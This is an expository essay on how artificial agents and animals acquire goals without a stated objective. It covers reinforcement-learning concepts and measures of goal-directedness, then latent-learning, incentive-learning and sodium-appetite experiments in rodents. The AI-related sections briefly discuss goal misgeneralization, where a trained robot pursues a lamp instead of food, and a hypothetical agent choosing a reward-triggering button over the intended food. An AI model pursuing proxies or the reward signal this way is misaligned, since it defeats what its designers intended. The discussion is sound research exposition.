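# How agents learn what to want when no objective is stated

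## What does it mean for an objective to be unstated?

In psychology and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat, a person, a robot, or a chess program. Most research on how agents learn supplies the objective in advance. An experimenter puts food at the end of a maze, or a programmer defines a score, and then studies how quickly the learner improves. An objective is unstated when nobody has supplied one to the agent. Either a standard of success exists and the agent has to infer it, or no standard exists until the agent adopts one. A young animal exploring a burrow is roughly in this position, and so is an AI system placed in an unfamiliar game without instructions.

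### A maze with no food in it

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out this vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. A very small maze is enough to introduce the terms.

A rat, or a small wheeled robot, starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze that has no food in it yet. The rat or robot is the agent and everything else is the environment, though Sutton and Barto place the boundary inside the body. They count as environment anything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's motors, the rat's muscles and the machinery that computes rewards. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which here is one of four positions: the foot of the stem, the junction, the end of the left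 arm or the end of the right arm. An action is a move the agent can choose, and a policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can include randomness, such as turning left at the junction eight times in ten. A reward is a number that an artificial agent receives after each action, though for animals the word usually means an outcome such as food.

Now put food at the left end. Reaching it brings a reward of 1 and ends the run; every other move brings 0. Designers usually want sooner to count for more than later, so they discount, which means shrinking each later reward by a further factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximize, the return, is then

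G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the food arrives on its second move and earns 0.9. One that tries the right arm first arrives on its fourth move and earns 0.9³, about 0.73. Without discounting, both earn 1. Sutton and Barto have an exercise on this in which a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, applies no discount, and finds that the robot gets no better at escaping. Most likely the designer wanted a quick escape but forgot to include speed in the objective, so even a stated objective can leave out part of what someone meant.

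If we take the food away again, G is 0 whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including pacing, patrolling the arms and sitting at the junction. The empty T-maze is a controlled Markov process, which has states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to another, but no reward function or discount rate. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) work with environments of this kind in *General agents contain world models*.

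An agent with no objective can still wander through a maze and learn that a left turn at the junction leads to the left end, and that the way back leads to the junction. This knowledge is a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses of the term that range from predictors of an environment's dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. The narrow sense is useful for an agent without an objective because it doesn't involve reward. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation, within some bounded error, of the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state.

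### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Suppose an experimenter puts food on the left side of a maze only after the agent has visited the right side, and doesn't tell the agent this rule. The agent is in the same position as someone playing an unfamiliar game. The objective is hidden and feedback is rare, but there is a right answer, and a correct guess will eventually be rewarded. The difficulty is the long period before the first success, when every policy the agent has tried has earned zero reward and its experience is the same as it would be in a maze with no food.

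In other cases, the agent will never receive a reward, but people have already acted in its environment and left evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that Alice sends to a purple door, forgetting to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. In another example, the robot is given no task and sees only apple trees and a basket with two apples in it. Here too there is a right answer, which depends on what Alice wants, but nothing in the robot's surroundings will confirm it.

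A maze can also be truly empty, with no hidden rule and no previous occupant, so that nothing about success remains to be discovered. The agent can still set its own objective, such as going wherever its predictions are worst. Animals also explore such places systematically. Rodents in a new T-maze tend to enter the arm they did not choose last time, without training or reinforcement. An agent's choice of objective here may be dull or unhelpful, but it is hard to see what would make it incorrect.

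In the last situation, reward is plentiful and timely, but it fits several objectives equally well. Suppose an experimenter trains a robot with food always at the left end, where a lamp also always burns. "Turn left", "go to the lamp" and "go to the food" all earn the same reward, so more training in the same setup cannot distinguish them. Alex Turner gives a similar example in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where the goal is the only red object around, so selecting an agent for reward also selects it for reaching red objects. In the robot's case, somebody has to move the lamp before going to it differs from going to the food. If the robot then heads competently for the lamp and ignores the food, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

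The differences matter because a remedy for one situation can be useless or harmful in another. Bolder exploration helps in the unfamiliar game, where there is a signal to find, but it breaks the vase in Alice's room. The robot with the lamp already has plenty of signal but lacks a run in which the lamp and the food are in different places.

### Knowing the maze and wanting something in it

An agent can understand its surroundings fully and still not know what to do in them. Everything there is to know about how the maze works can be written as a table of which move leads from where to where. Because the maze is symmetrical, swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout leaves the table unchanged. Nothing calculated from the table alone can therefore favour the left end over the right, except by an arbitrary tie-break. Two robots can have the same table while one heads for the left end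 and the other for the right.

The junction is a partial exception. Both arms are one move away, so the structure of the maze gives an agent that likes to keep its options open a reason to wait there. But liking open options is already a want, and the agent can use the table only to work out how to satisfy it. An agent that preferred to be as far as possible from any choice could use the same table to walk to the end of an arm.

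The traces other people leave narrow the gap but do not close it either. A good enough world model will include the fact that Alice wants apples in the basket, but knowing this is not enough to make an agent pick apples for her.

Richens and colleagues give a tidy account of how the pieces fit. A planner combines a world model with a goal and obtains a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring what someone wants from what they do, combines a policy with a world model and obtains a goal. Their own theorem covers the remaining combination: given an agent's policy and the goals it can follow, one can recover a world model. The method offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals and notes which it takes, since a competent agent takes the one it has better odds of achieving. Consider an agent that can handle goals made of up to n successive sub-goals, and whose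 success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. The error in the recovered probability P of any given transition is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half the time, we can recover its probability to within 0.1 from an agent that handles 51 sub-goals with no shortfall. An agent therefore needs knowledge of the world to be competent at many goals. The theorem does not show that this knowledge determines which goals to pursue. Someone gives the agent each goal as an input, and the recovered model is compatible with any goal it is given next.

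Because an agent's goal and its model are separate, someone who knows the goal but not the model may also be unable to predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts their effects for ordinary patients. Some patients then take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper gives two internal models that the AI could have, which agree on all the ordinary cases but differ on these new patients. One model gives the first treatment a success rate of 20% and the second 80%, while the other gives them 80% and 40%. The AI would therefore prescribe a different treatment depending on which model it had, even though its goal would be the same.

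### When is it fair to say that an agent has a goal?

A rat cannot report its goals, and a robot's report may be unreliable, so most researchers start from behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end or the other, and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The measure is how much better than a coin flip we can predict the mouse's behaviour by assuming that it wants the cheese, using whichever level of skill gives the best prediction. On a logarithmic scale, this prediction scores −0.50 and the coin flip −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese has a goal-directedness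 of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because the measure depends on how systematically the mouse responds to the cheese and not on which direction it runs.

If predicting a system's behavior well were enough to show that it has an objective, a rock that happens to fit a pipe could count as wanting to block it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds a stricter test, which is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences and it had the chance to learn this. The rock fails because it would stay put in a wider pipe. The paper's example of a system that passes is a mouse on ice that can head left or right but slips the other way one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time and heading left 30%. If the cheese were moved so that these odds reversed, and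 the mouse could learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese would switch direction. A robot whose policy no longer changes after training generally fails the test too, and Kenton and colleagues accept the implication that the agent is the training process that shaped it.

Psychologists who study animals use much the same criteria. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a paper on actions and habits, counts an action as goal-directed if it responds to changes in what it causes and to changes in how much that outcome is worth. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria *GOALIATH* reviews, describe these two requirements in terms of belief and desire. In the T-maze, an experimenter would test them separately, first by making the left turn no longer lead to the food, then by making the food unpleasant. A rat that keeps turning left regardless is acting out of habit.

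All these tests need something in the maze to vary. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, remove the cheese and point out that a mouse looking for it can no longer be told from one wandering at random. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives zero here, as its designers intended, since no agent can count as directed at something it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the maximum, so all behaviours are equally cheese-directed. They also ask whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. That conclusion seems stronger than the examples support, since swapping the cheese for another food would settle at least some of those questions. But behaviour in the empty maze does leave the goal unclear, because a methodical search of both arms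 fits a hungry mouse and a merely curious one equally well.

A language model's failure may reflect weak ability, so it can be poor evidence of the model's aims. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B walk through grid mazes to a marked square. When the maze also contained a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the square 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. It may have absorbed from its training text that keys in mazes are for collecting, or it may have miscounted steps near a distracting object. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers need to look inside the model as well as at its behaviour, and they decode rough maps and plans from its internal activity. The most workable reading of all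 this is that a goal is the outcome an agent's behaviour reliably steers towards, including in situations it never met in training.

### Why a reward is not yet a goal

In reinforcement learning, Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) works out what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. It does this both for goals as the agent's own desires and for goals as what a designer desires of the agent. An engineer who rewards a robot for reaching food has expressed a goal in the second sense, but the robot may not have acquired that goal, or any goal, as a desire of its own.

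Turner's essay answers this by describing how reward changes a learner. In the training methods he considers, a reward adjusts the network so that the kinds of action that led to it become more likely in similar situations. Whichever response was active in the robot when it reached the food, whether to the food or to the lamp, grows stronger. This process doesn't require the robot to represent the reward number or care about it. Suppose the right arm contains a button that triggers the reward signal but delivers no food. Turner would call the robot a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the button over the food, and he expects most trained agents not to.

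In a maze this small, Turner could easily be wrong. Certain learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the reward-maximizing policy if they try every action often enough, and a robot with four states to explore will try the button. If the button gives more reward than the food, the robot will end up at the button. Turner replies that agents in large worlds never explore so exhaustively, though he grants that an agent that hits the button early in training would become more likely to hit it again. A contributor to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the thesis fails even for the algorithms Turner had in mind, because training can produce a network that itself learns as it goes. Part of the disagreement arises because "reward" is used in two senses. In a talk on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx distinguishes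 the requirement that reward be a simple signal for updating the learner from the requirement that it be what the learner is trying to achieve. Food in the left arm can meet the first requirement on every run without showing whether the robot is after the food, the lamp, the left-hand side or the reward number itself.

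## What do animals learn before any reward is available?

In the 1920s, psychologists began running rats through mazes with no food in them to test Edward Thorndike's theory of reward. Thorndike had proposed that an animal learns when a connection between a stimulus and a response grows stronger, and that this happens only if something satisfying accompanies or follows the response. Clark Hull later proposed that the reward has to reduce a drive such as hunger. *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats* (Croake, 1963) contrasts both theories with Edward Tolman's view that an animal can learn what leads to what by coming across it, and that reward mostly gives it a reason to show what it knows. An empty maze is a good test because a hungry rat should not learn the way to the far end if Thorndike or Hull is right.

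### Food on the eleventh day

H. C. Blodgett published the first important experiment of this kind in 1929, at Berkeley, and coined the term latent learning. He put three groups of rats through a maze once a day. The maze had six units, with blind alleys off the correct path. One group found food in the goal box every day. Another found the box empty for six days, ate in the home cage about two hours after each run, and first found food in the maze on the seventh day. The third group first found food there on the third day. Blodgett counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. The rats' errors hardly fell while the box was empty, but they fell steeply in the days right after the rats first found food there, to about the level of the group that had found it every day.

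Tolman and C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food, one never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onwards. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes curves in which these rats seem to make slightly fewer errors over the final week than the rats that had found food from the start. The rats that never found food also improved a little over the 17 days, which critics later emphasized.

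Rats that found food from the first day needed many rewarded runs to bring their errors down, but rats that first found it on day 11 needed only one meal. If rats learned the route only from being fed, both groups should have needed about the same number of rewarded runs. A meal at the end of 14 choice points also gives a rat almost no information about which of its turns were right. The day-11 rats must have learned most of the route during the ten days without food, though their wandering gave little sign of it.

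### Tolman's map

Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" drew on these results to argue that a rat turns its impressions into a rough map of routes and places, then acts on that map. He compared the brain to a map room and rejected the comparison to a telephone exchange, in which learning only opens and closes lines between incoming stimuli and outgoing movements. He thought some of these maps are narrow strips containing a single path to the goal, while others cover enough ground for the rat to cope when its starting point moves or its usual path is blocked.

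His best-known evidence for the broader kind came from an experiment with Ritchie and Kalish. Rats learned to cross a circular table, enter an alley and follow a roundabout route to food. After 12 runs, the experimenters blocked the alley and added a fan of new paths around the table. The rats most often chose a path that ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. But a lamp had shone along the last stretch of the original route, so the rats may have been heading for the light. Several later attempts also failed to reproduce the result. In a follow-up, Ritchie started the rats from the opposite side of the room. They tended to choose paths leading to the correct side of the room, but not to the exact spot.

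Tolman's article also describes rats working out what an experimenter wants. In a typical discrimination test, a rat chooses between two doors, and the experimenter has decided that the white one, for example, is always right. People in such tests know the instructions, and they look back and forth more when the choice is hard. Rats new to the task looked back and forth more when the choice was easy (white and black) than when it was hard (white and grey). Tolman thought most of their learning consisted of finding out that brightness mattered and position did not, since nobody had told them, and that a large difference in brightness made this easier to notice. Once the rats had mastered the task, they hesitated most over the hard choices, as people do.

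Krech gave rats a box with four choice points and randomized the correct door at each, so no rule worked. Individual rats still chose systematically. A rat might take nearly every right-hand door for a while, then nearly every left-hand one, then the dark ones. These experiments used food or other incentives, so they do not show learning without reward. They are early examples of an animal guessing at an existing standard of success.

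Scholars disagree about how literally Tolman meant the map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that it was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour that psychologists study, that Tolman never left behaviourism, and that he hardly mentioned maps again in the remaining 12 years of his career. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, critics at the time, granted that the experiments were a problem for Tolman's opponents but thought that words like "map" hid gaps in his theory. Their criticism has merit, because a rat that "has a map" might store distances and directions, only a list of which place comes after which, or a table of how often each place will lead to each other place (a more recent proposal called the successor representation). Any of these could get the rat through a 14-unit maze on day 12.

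### Which versions of the experiment worked

Thistlethwaite published a critical review of these experiments in 1951. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, counted 76 references in the review and at least thirty more studies in the six years that followed. Thistlethwaite sorted the experiments into four designs, which differ in what the rats do first and what the experimenter then changes.

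| What the rats do first | What the experimenter changes | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Run through a maze without food, one trial at a time | Puts food at the end | Mostly positive, with two failed repetitions |
| Explore or live in an empty maze | Puts food in it | Mostly positive, and the most consistent |
| Run to food or water while needing neither | Makes them hungry or thirsty | Contradictory |
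| Run while hungry or thirsty, in a maze that also holds something they do not need | Switches the need | Contradictory |

Croake lists eight positive reports and two failures to repeat Blodgett's result, one by Reynolds and one by Meehl and MacCorquodale. Both of the failed studies used dry food pellets. Blodgett's rats were thirsty as well as hungry, and his food was a mash soaked in water, so it met both needs. This difference in food is a plausible reason for the failures, since a rat needs a strong enough incentive before it will show what it knows. Reynolds had also used rats from an earlier maze experiment.

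Free exploration produced clearer results. Haney gave rats 72 hours in a maze, spread over four nights, while a control group spent the same nights in a plain rectangular runway. Once food was available, the explorers at first entered half as many blind alleys as the controls, and they stayed ahead throughout 18 days of testing. Buxton worried that rats might like the goal box because the experimenter picked them up there, so he varied where he put them into the maze and took them out. After three nights, he gave each rat a few bites of food in the goal box and then put it at the entrance. The rats that knew the maze still did better. Karn and Porter used much shorter periods of exploration and found a difference in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant.

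John Seward tested rats on a single choice. They explored a T-maze with two different end boxes for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day he put each rat directly into one of the boxes, where it found food for the first time, and then moved it to the start of the maze. Almost all of them ran to the side where they had found food, while rats that had not explored the maze chose at chance. The explorers had never run to food in that maze, so food could not have strengthened the turn they took.

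When Seward removed either the differences between the boxes or the view of the room outside, the rats did no better than chance. Strain ran a similar test with an electric shock instead of food. The rats explored a row of six compartments, received a shock in a separate copy of one end box, and then went back into the row. Fifty-three of 80 moved away from the end where that box belonged.

The experiment Tolman thought best was by a rival, Kenneth Spence. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) describes Spence as perhaps the most prominent stimulus-response theorist in animal learning, and as strongly influenced by Hull. He and Lippitt built a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before every session, so they needed neither. Each rat made four runs a day for a week, two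 to each side, and after every run the experimenters moved it to a cage with other rats. Then they made half the rats hungry and half thirsty. On the first trial after this change, the hungry rats went left significantly more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite.

The rats had learned where the food and water were when they needed neither. Both arms had led equally often to the same small reward, a return to company. Hunger and thirst were familiar needs, unlike the lack of salt in the salt-appetite experiments. Even so, Philip Jensen found the results of both designs with unneeded food or water highly contradictory, and thought the added, irrelevant need made them hard to interpret. Tolman's article lists overly strong motivation among the things that make a map narrow. This may explain some of the failures, since a very thirsty rat may take little notice of food.

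### Was there really no reward?

The reinforcement theorists' simplest reply was that the experimenters had overlooked a reward. A rat that reaches an empty goal box gets out of the maze, which may itself be rewarding. *Returning to home cage serves as an effective reward for maze learning* (Taniuchi, Ohgi and Nishikawa, 2019) partly supports this. Some rats could walk straight from the end of a maze into their home cage, and they learned the maze about as well as hungry rats running for food. Others had to wait for an experimenter to lift them out and did significantly worse, possibly because they disliked the handling. The experimenters in the Y-maze study also moved the rats by hand, so any reward from leaving the maze was probably weak, but it may not have been zero.

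Meehl and MacCorquodale built a fuller explanation on the same idea, and it fits the sudden drop in errors surprisingly well. In Hull's theory, the tendency to make a response is the strength of the habit multiplied by the strength of the drive. Suppose, for illustration, that ten days of small, unnoticed rewards have given the correct turn a habit strength of 3 and the wrong turn a strength of 2. With a drive of 1, the two tendencies differ by 1, and the rat still makes many errors. After the rat finds food, the sight of the maze begins to arouse an extra drive for food. If the total drive rises to 5, the tendencies become 15 and 10, a difference of 5, and errors fall overnight although neither habit has changed.

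On Meehl and MacCorquodale's account, food affects performance and not learning, as Tolman also said. They disagreed with him about where the habits, or the map, had come from. The slight improvement of rats that never found food fits their account, and so does Philip Jensen's citation of a finding that rats in such mazes learn to avoid the blind alleys within as little as fifteen minutes. The learning in Blodgett's design was therefore not wholly latent.

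Philip Jensen favoured a different explanation, that the rats get tired of dead ends. A rat in a blind alley has to stay there until it turns round, and it gradually loses interest in the sights and smells there. It then drifts towards the correct path without knowing where that path leads. Jensen tested this with three experiments. Six hours of exploring a maze with ordinary blind alleys gave rats a clear advantage once food appeared. The advantage disappeared when he closed off the blind alleys during exploration, so that the rats saw only the correct path, and also when he used a network of connected hexagons with no dead ends.

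These results suggest that avoiding dead ends accounts for part of the advantage in the classic mazes. They are weaker evidence against the idea that rats form maps. Rats that had never seen the blind alleys could not have known which openings led nowhere, and Jensen admitted that the design of this experiment was unclear. In the hexagons, many routes led to the food, so a rat that knew the layout had less to gain.

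None of these explanations easily accounts for the rats in the Y-maze. They went to both sides equally often and were treated the same way after each run, so their habits of turning left and right should have been equally strong. Hunger would multiply both habits equally, so it couldn't make the rats prefer one side. The maze also had no dead ends that could have grown stale. A reinforcement theorist would have to add something, such as an anticipation of food that forms on the left and that hunger can later reawaken, which would make the theory look much like Tolman's.

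Introductory textbooks usually leave all this out. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 published between 1948 and 2004. He found textbooks stating that the experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that a cognitive map is the only explanation left. The textbooks also tended to accept the map without question and to describe B. F. Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who held that reinforcement is necessary for learning. This mistake about Skinner is an old one, since Croake's thesis makes a similar claim.

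The experiments showed that rats can learn where a thing is while they have no need of it, and can use that knowledge when the need arises without first practising the response. Seward's T-maze and the Y-maze are much better evidence for this than the famous drop in errors on day 12. Robert Jensen is right that the experiments can't establish the stronger claim that rats learn without any reinforcement. No experimenter can show that a rat got nothing out of a run, and a theorist who may count any relief or novelty as reinforcement will always find some.

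### Mice left alone overnight

Recent experiments avoid some of the old problems because nobody handles the animals. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a home cage to a dark maze that branches six times and ends in 64 dead ends. They left each of 20 mice alone with it for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty, and for them a spout in one dead end gave a drop of water at most every 90 seconds. The other ten had food and water in the cage and received no reward in the maze. The researchers excluded from the analysis one mouse that barely entered the maze.

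All ten thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. The direct route from the entrance takes six correct choices, each among three options, and the mice's rate of wrong turns fell to about 37% of its earlier value with every ten drops they drank. Mice need about 10,000 trials to reach their best performance in a standard laboratory task that involves only one choice between two options, turning a wheel left or right depending on which side a light appears. A plausible reason for the difference is that a mouse in the maze already knows something about it before getting the first drop.

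The best evidence in this experiment for learning before reward is how the mice returned to the exit. On their first deep trip into the maze, nearly all of them reached a dead end and then took a direct path out. A mouse choosing at random would get the six three-way choices right once in 729 attempts. The mice were not retracing their steps, since their routes in and out usually shared only the central junction. Nor had they built up the route by practising shorter returns, because the longest returns came first. Getting home may well be rewarding, as it was for the rats of Taniuchi and colleagues, but a reward at the end of the first return cannot have taught the mouse how to make that return. Part of the skill may be innate, since mice at a junction have a mild preference for turning into a side branch, which is often the correct choice on the way out of this maze.

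The mice without any reward in the maze spent 44% of the night there, against 47% for the thirsty ones, and explored just as efficiently. A mouse in either group visited about 83 dead ends, counting repeats, before it had seen half of the 64. A random walker would need about 139 visits and a perfect searcher 32. Rosenberg and colleagues also simulated a walker with no memory beyond its last move and just four turning preferences, such as a tendency to alternate left and right. It reached about 87% of the mice's efficiency, so systematic exploration is poor evidence that the mice had a map of the maze. Whether the unrewarded mice had one remains untested, because no one gave them a reason to use what they had learned, as Blodgett did on the seventh day.

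Some of the thirsty mice also improved abruptly. One found the water after 75 seconds, but its rate of drinking jumped fivefold only at 1,380 seconds. At 2,070 seconds, it began taking long direct paths to the water from elsewhere in the maze five times as often. At least five of the ten mice showed similar sudden changes. Errors can evidently drop suddenly during ordinary rewarded learning, so a sudden drop alone does not prove that the learning happened earlier. Tolman and Honzik's argument still holds because the errors of a whole group fell right after the first meal, and much faster than in rats that had found food from the beginning.

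Two other studies of mice address the period before the reward more directly. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* (2022), mice explored an arena with a shelter and more than one route to it. When a threat later appeared, they tended to take the shortest route, which they had learned before experiencing any danger. They did not always choose it, possibly because their learning was incomplete or because being hard to predict is an advantage. The mice had to learn the layout, but they did not need trial and error to learn which escape route to take.

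In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) tested mice in a reconfigurable three-dimensional labyrinth. Mice that had never seen it solved a complex route within a few rewards. The computational models that the researchers fitted suggest that much of the learning happened before the first reward, while the mice were building a model of the maze. The study didn't test this directly, but it agrees with the older experiments on exploration. Surprisingly, mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could do all of this too, and remembered the task for weeks. They learned later than normal mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently. Many researchers since the 1970s have thought that the brain keeps its map in the hippocampus, but mice seem to manage this kind of learning without one.

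Animals can learn about images, as well as places, without reward. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual areas of the mouse brain. Some mice learned tasks in which images predicted a reward, and others saw the same images with no reward at all. Neurons changed their responses as the first group got better at the tasks, and most of the same changes appeared in the second group, so those changes did not depend on reward. In behavioural tests, mice that had already seen the images learned a later task faster. Only the mice trained on a task developed a signal, towards the front of the higher visual areas, that rose as they came to expect a reward.

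## How does an animal come to want one thing rather than another?

The rats in the Y-shaped maze knew where both the food and the water were, and hunger or thirst determined which way they ran. Experiments since the 1980s have shown that in some of a rat's behavior, bodily needs determine what it wants and learning supplies only the route, but that this isn't true of much of the rest.

### Finding out what a food is worth

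In the late 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats in a box with a lever and a chain. One earned a sugar solution and the other earned food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them with both devices disconnected. Because the rats could not taste either outcome during this extinction test, their choices depended on what they already knew. Dry pellets do not help with thirst, but the rats favoured the device that had produced the sugar solution only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. The other rats worked the lever and the chain as if the two outcomes were worth the same.

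Dickinson and Dawson proposed that an animal learns how much an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state, a process they called incentive learning. Tolman had proposed much the same thing in 1949. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) tested the idea with thirst alone. For six days, 32 rats alternated between a day of thirst and a day of free access to water. Half drank a flavoured solution on the thirsty days, and the other half drank it on the days with free water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that solution. Before the extinction test, half of each group had unlimited water.

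| State when first drinking the solution | State at the test | Lever presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the third row were not thirsty, yet they pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats, though the apparent excess was not statistically significant. They had only ever drunk the solution while thirsty, so they had no reason to think it was worth less now. When Lopez and colleagues reconnected the lever, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones, apparently because a few drinks were enough to teach them that the solution was worth less when they were not thirsty.

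A second experiment suggested that the rats had learned how much they valued what the lever produced, and not just the box. Each of 24 rats first drank only one of two solutions while not thirsty, then learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. The rats were later tested while not thirsty, with neither action producing a drink (an extinction test). They worked less at the action that had earned the solution they had previously drunk without thirst. Both solutions had come in the same box, so the rats must have known which action produced which drink.

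The same pattern appears beyond drinking. Hendersen and Graham taught rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp, then cooled the room. The rats kept avoiding the lamp, even though its heat would now have been welcome, unless they had previously felt it in the cold. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar results for foods that have made a rat ill, for drug states and for sexual rewards. They propose that consuming something produces a feeling, which the rat attaches to the taste and texture of what it consumed. The value that later guides an action is a memory of that feeling, so it can be out of date.

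### Wanting a salt that had always been disgusting

Salt seems to break this rule. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes an experiment that Krieckhaus and Wolf published in 1968. They trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever. Three groups earned solutions of different sodium salts, one earned potassium chloride, one calcium chloride and one plain water. They then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives, let them drink all the water they wanted, and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything. The rats that had earned sodium pressed two to three times as much as the others. Two more groups, one trained with table salt and one with water, took the test without being depleted and pressed no more than the depleted rats that had never earned sodium.

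As in the maze experiments on latent learning, the rats had learned where sodium came from before they needed it. But they also used this knowledge without ever having tasted sodium while depleted. Spector attributes this to an inborn link between the lack of sodium and its taste. An earlier experiment by Handal supports this explanation. Depleted rats given a salt solution for the first time licked it vigorously within seconds, long before it could have relieved their deficiency. They did the same with sodium bicarbonate but almost ignored potassium and calcium salts. Laboratory food contains some salt, so the taste was not entirely new, but the rats had never had the chance to learn that it cures a deficiency.

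Robinson and Berridge (2013) made the test much harsher in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They squirted salt water into rats' mouths through an implanted tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats will not usually drink it. Just before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound. A second lever, on the opposite wall, appeared before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

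The researchers then injected the 12 rats overnight with two drugs that mimic severe sodium loss, a state none of them had experienced before. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it. The sugar lever attracted them as much as before and the third lever still did not interest them, so they had not become more attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge grant that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a piece of metal as something to approach. That would explain why they nibbled the salt lever, but not why they chose that lever.

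### Why stored reward cannot explain it

In the simplest theories of reinforcement learning, a cue's value is a running summary of the outcomes that have followed it, and each new outcome raises or lowers that value. Every squirt of salt had been unpleasant, so the salt lever's value was negative. It was still negative when the lever first appeared on the test day, because no new outcome had yet changed it. The rats also had no earlier episode of sodium loss to draw on.

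Allowing bodily need to magnify the stored value does not help. Suppose the lever's stored value is −2 and the new need multiplies it by 20. The result is −40, and the rat should be more repelled than ever. Robinson and Berridge therefore use a formula that adds the effect of need. Leaving out later events, it is

V = r + log κ

where r is the stored value and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain's motivational systems. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and V stays at −2. If κ rises to 20, its natural logarithm is about 3 and V becomes about +1. The arithmetic works, but κ cannot be a general level of excitement, because the other two levers did not gain anything. It has to rise for cues that predict salt in particular, and the formula does not say how the brain picks those out.

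The rat must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and stored this separately from how bad the taste had been. An inborn system could then evaluate saltiness according to the body's present need. In the terms used for artificial agents, the rat had a small world model, and the inborn system supplied the value of the outcome it predicted. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* found the same for places. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When both drinks were removed, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. Swapping the two groups' bodily states reversed their preferences.

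Later in the test day, the rats in the lever experiment tasted the strong salt solution again and mostly showed signs of enjoying it. Several days later, with their sodium restored, they lost much of their interest in the lever, even though their latest experience of that solution had been good. This is a second problem for stored value, but a milder one, because the rats had been free to drink a weaker salt solution in the meantime.

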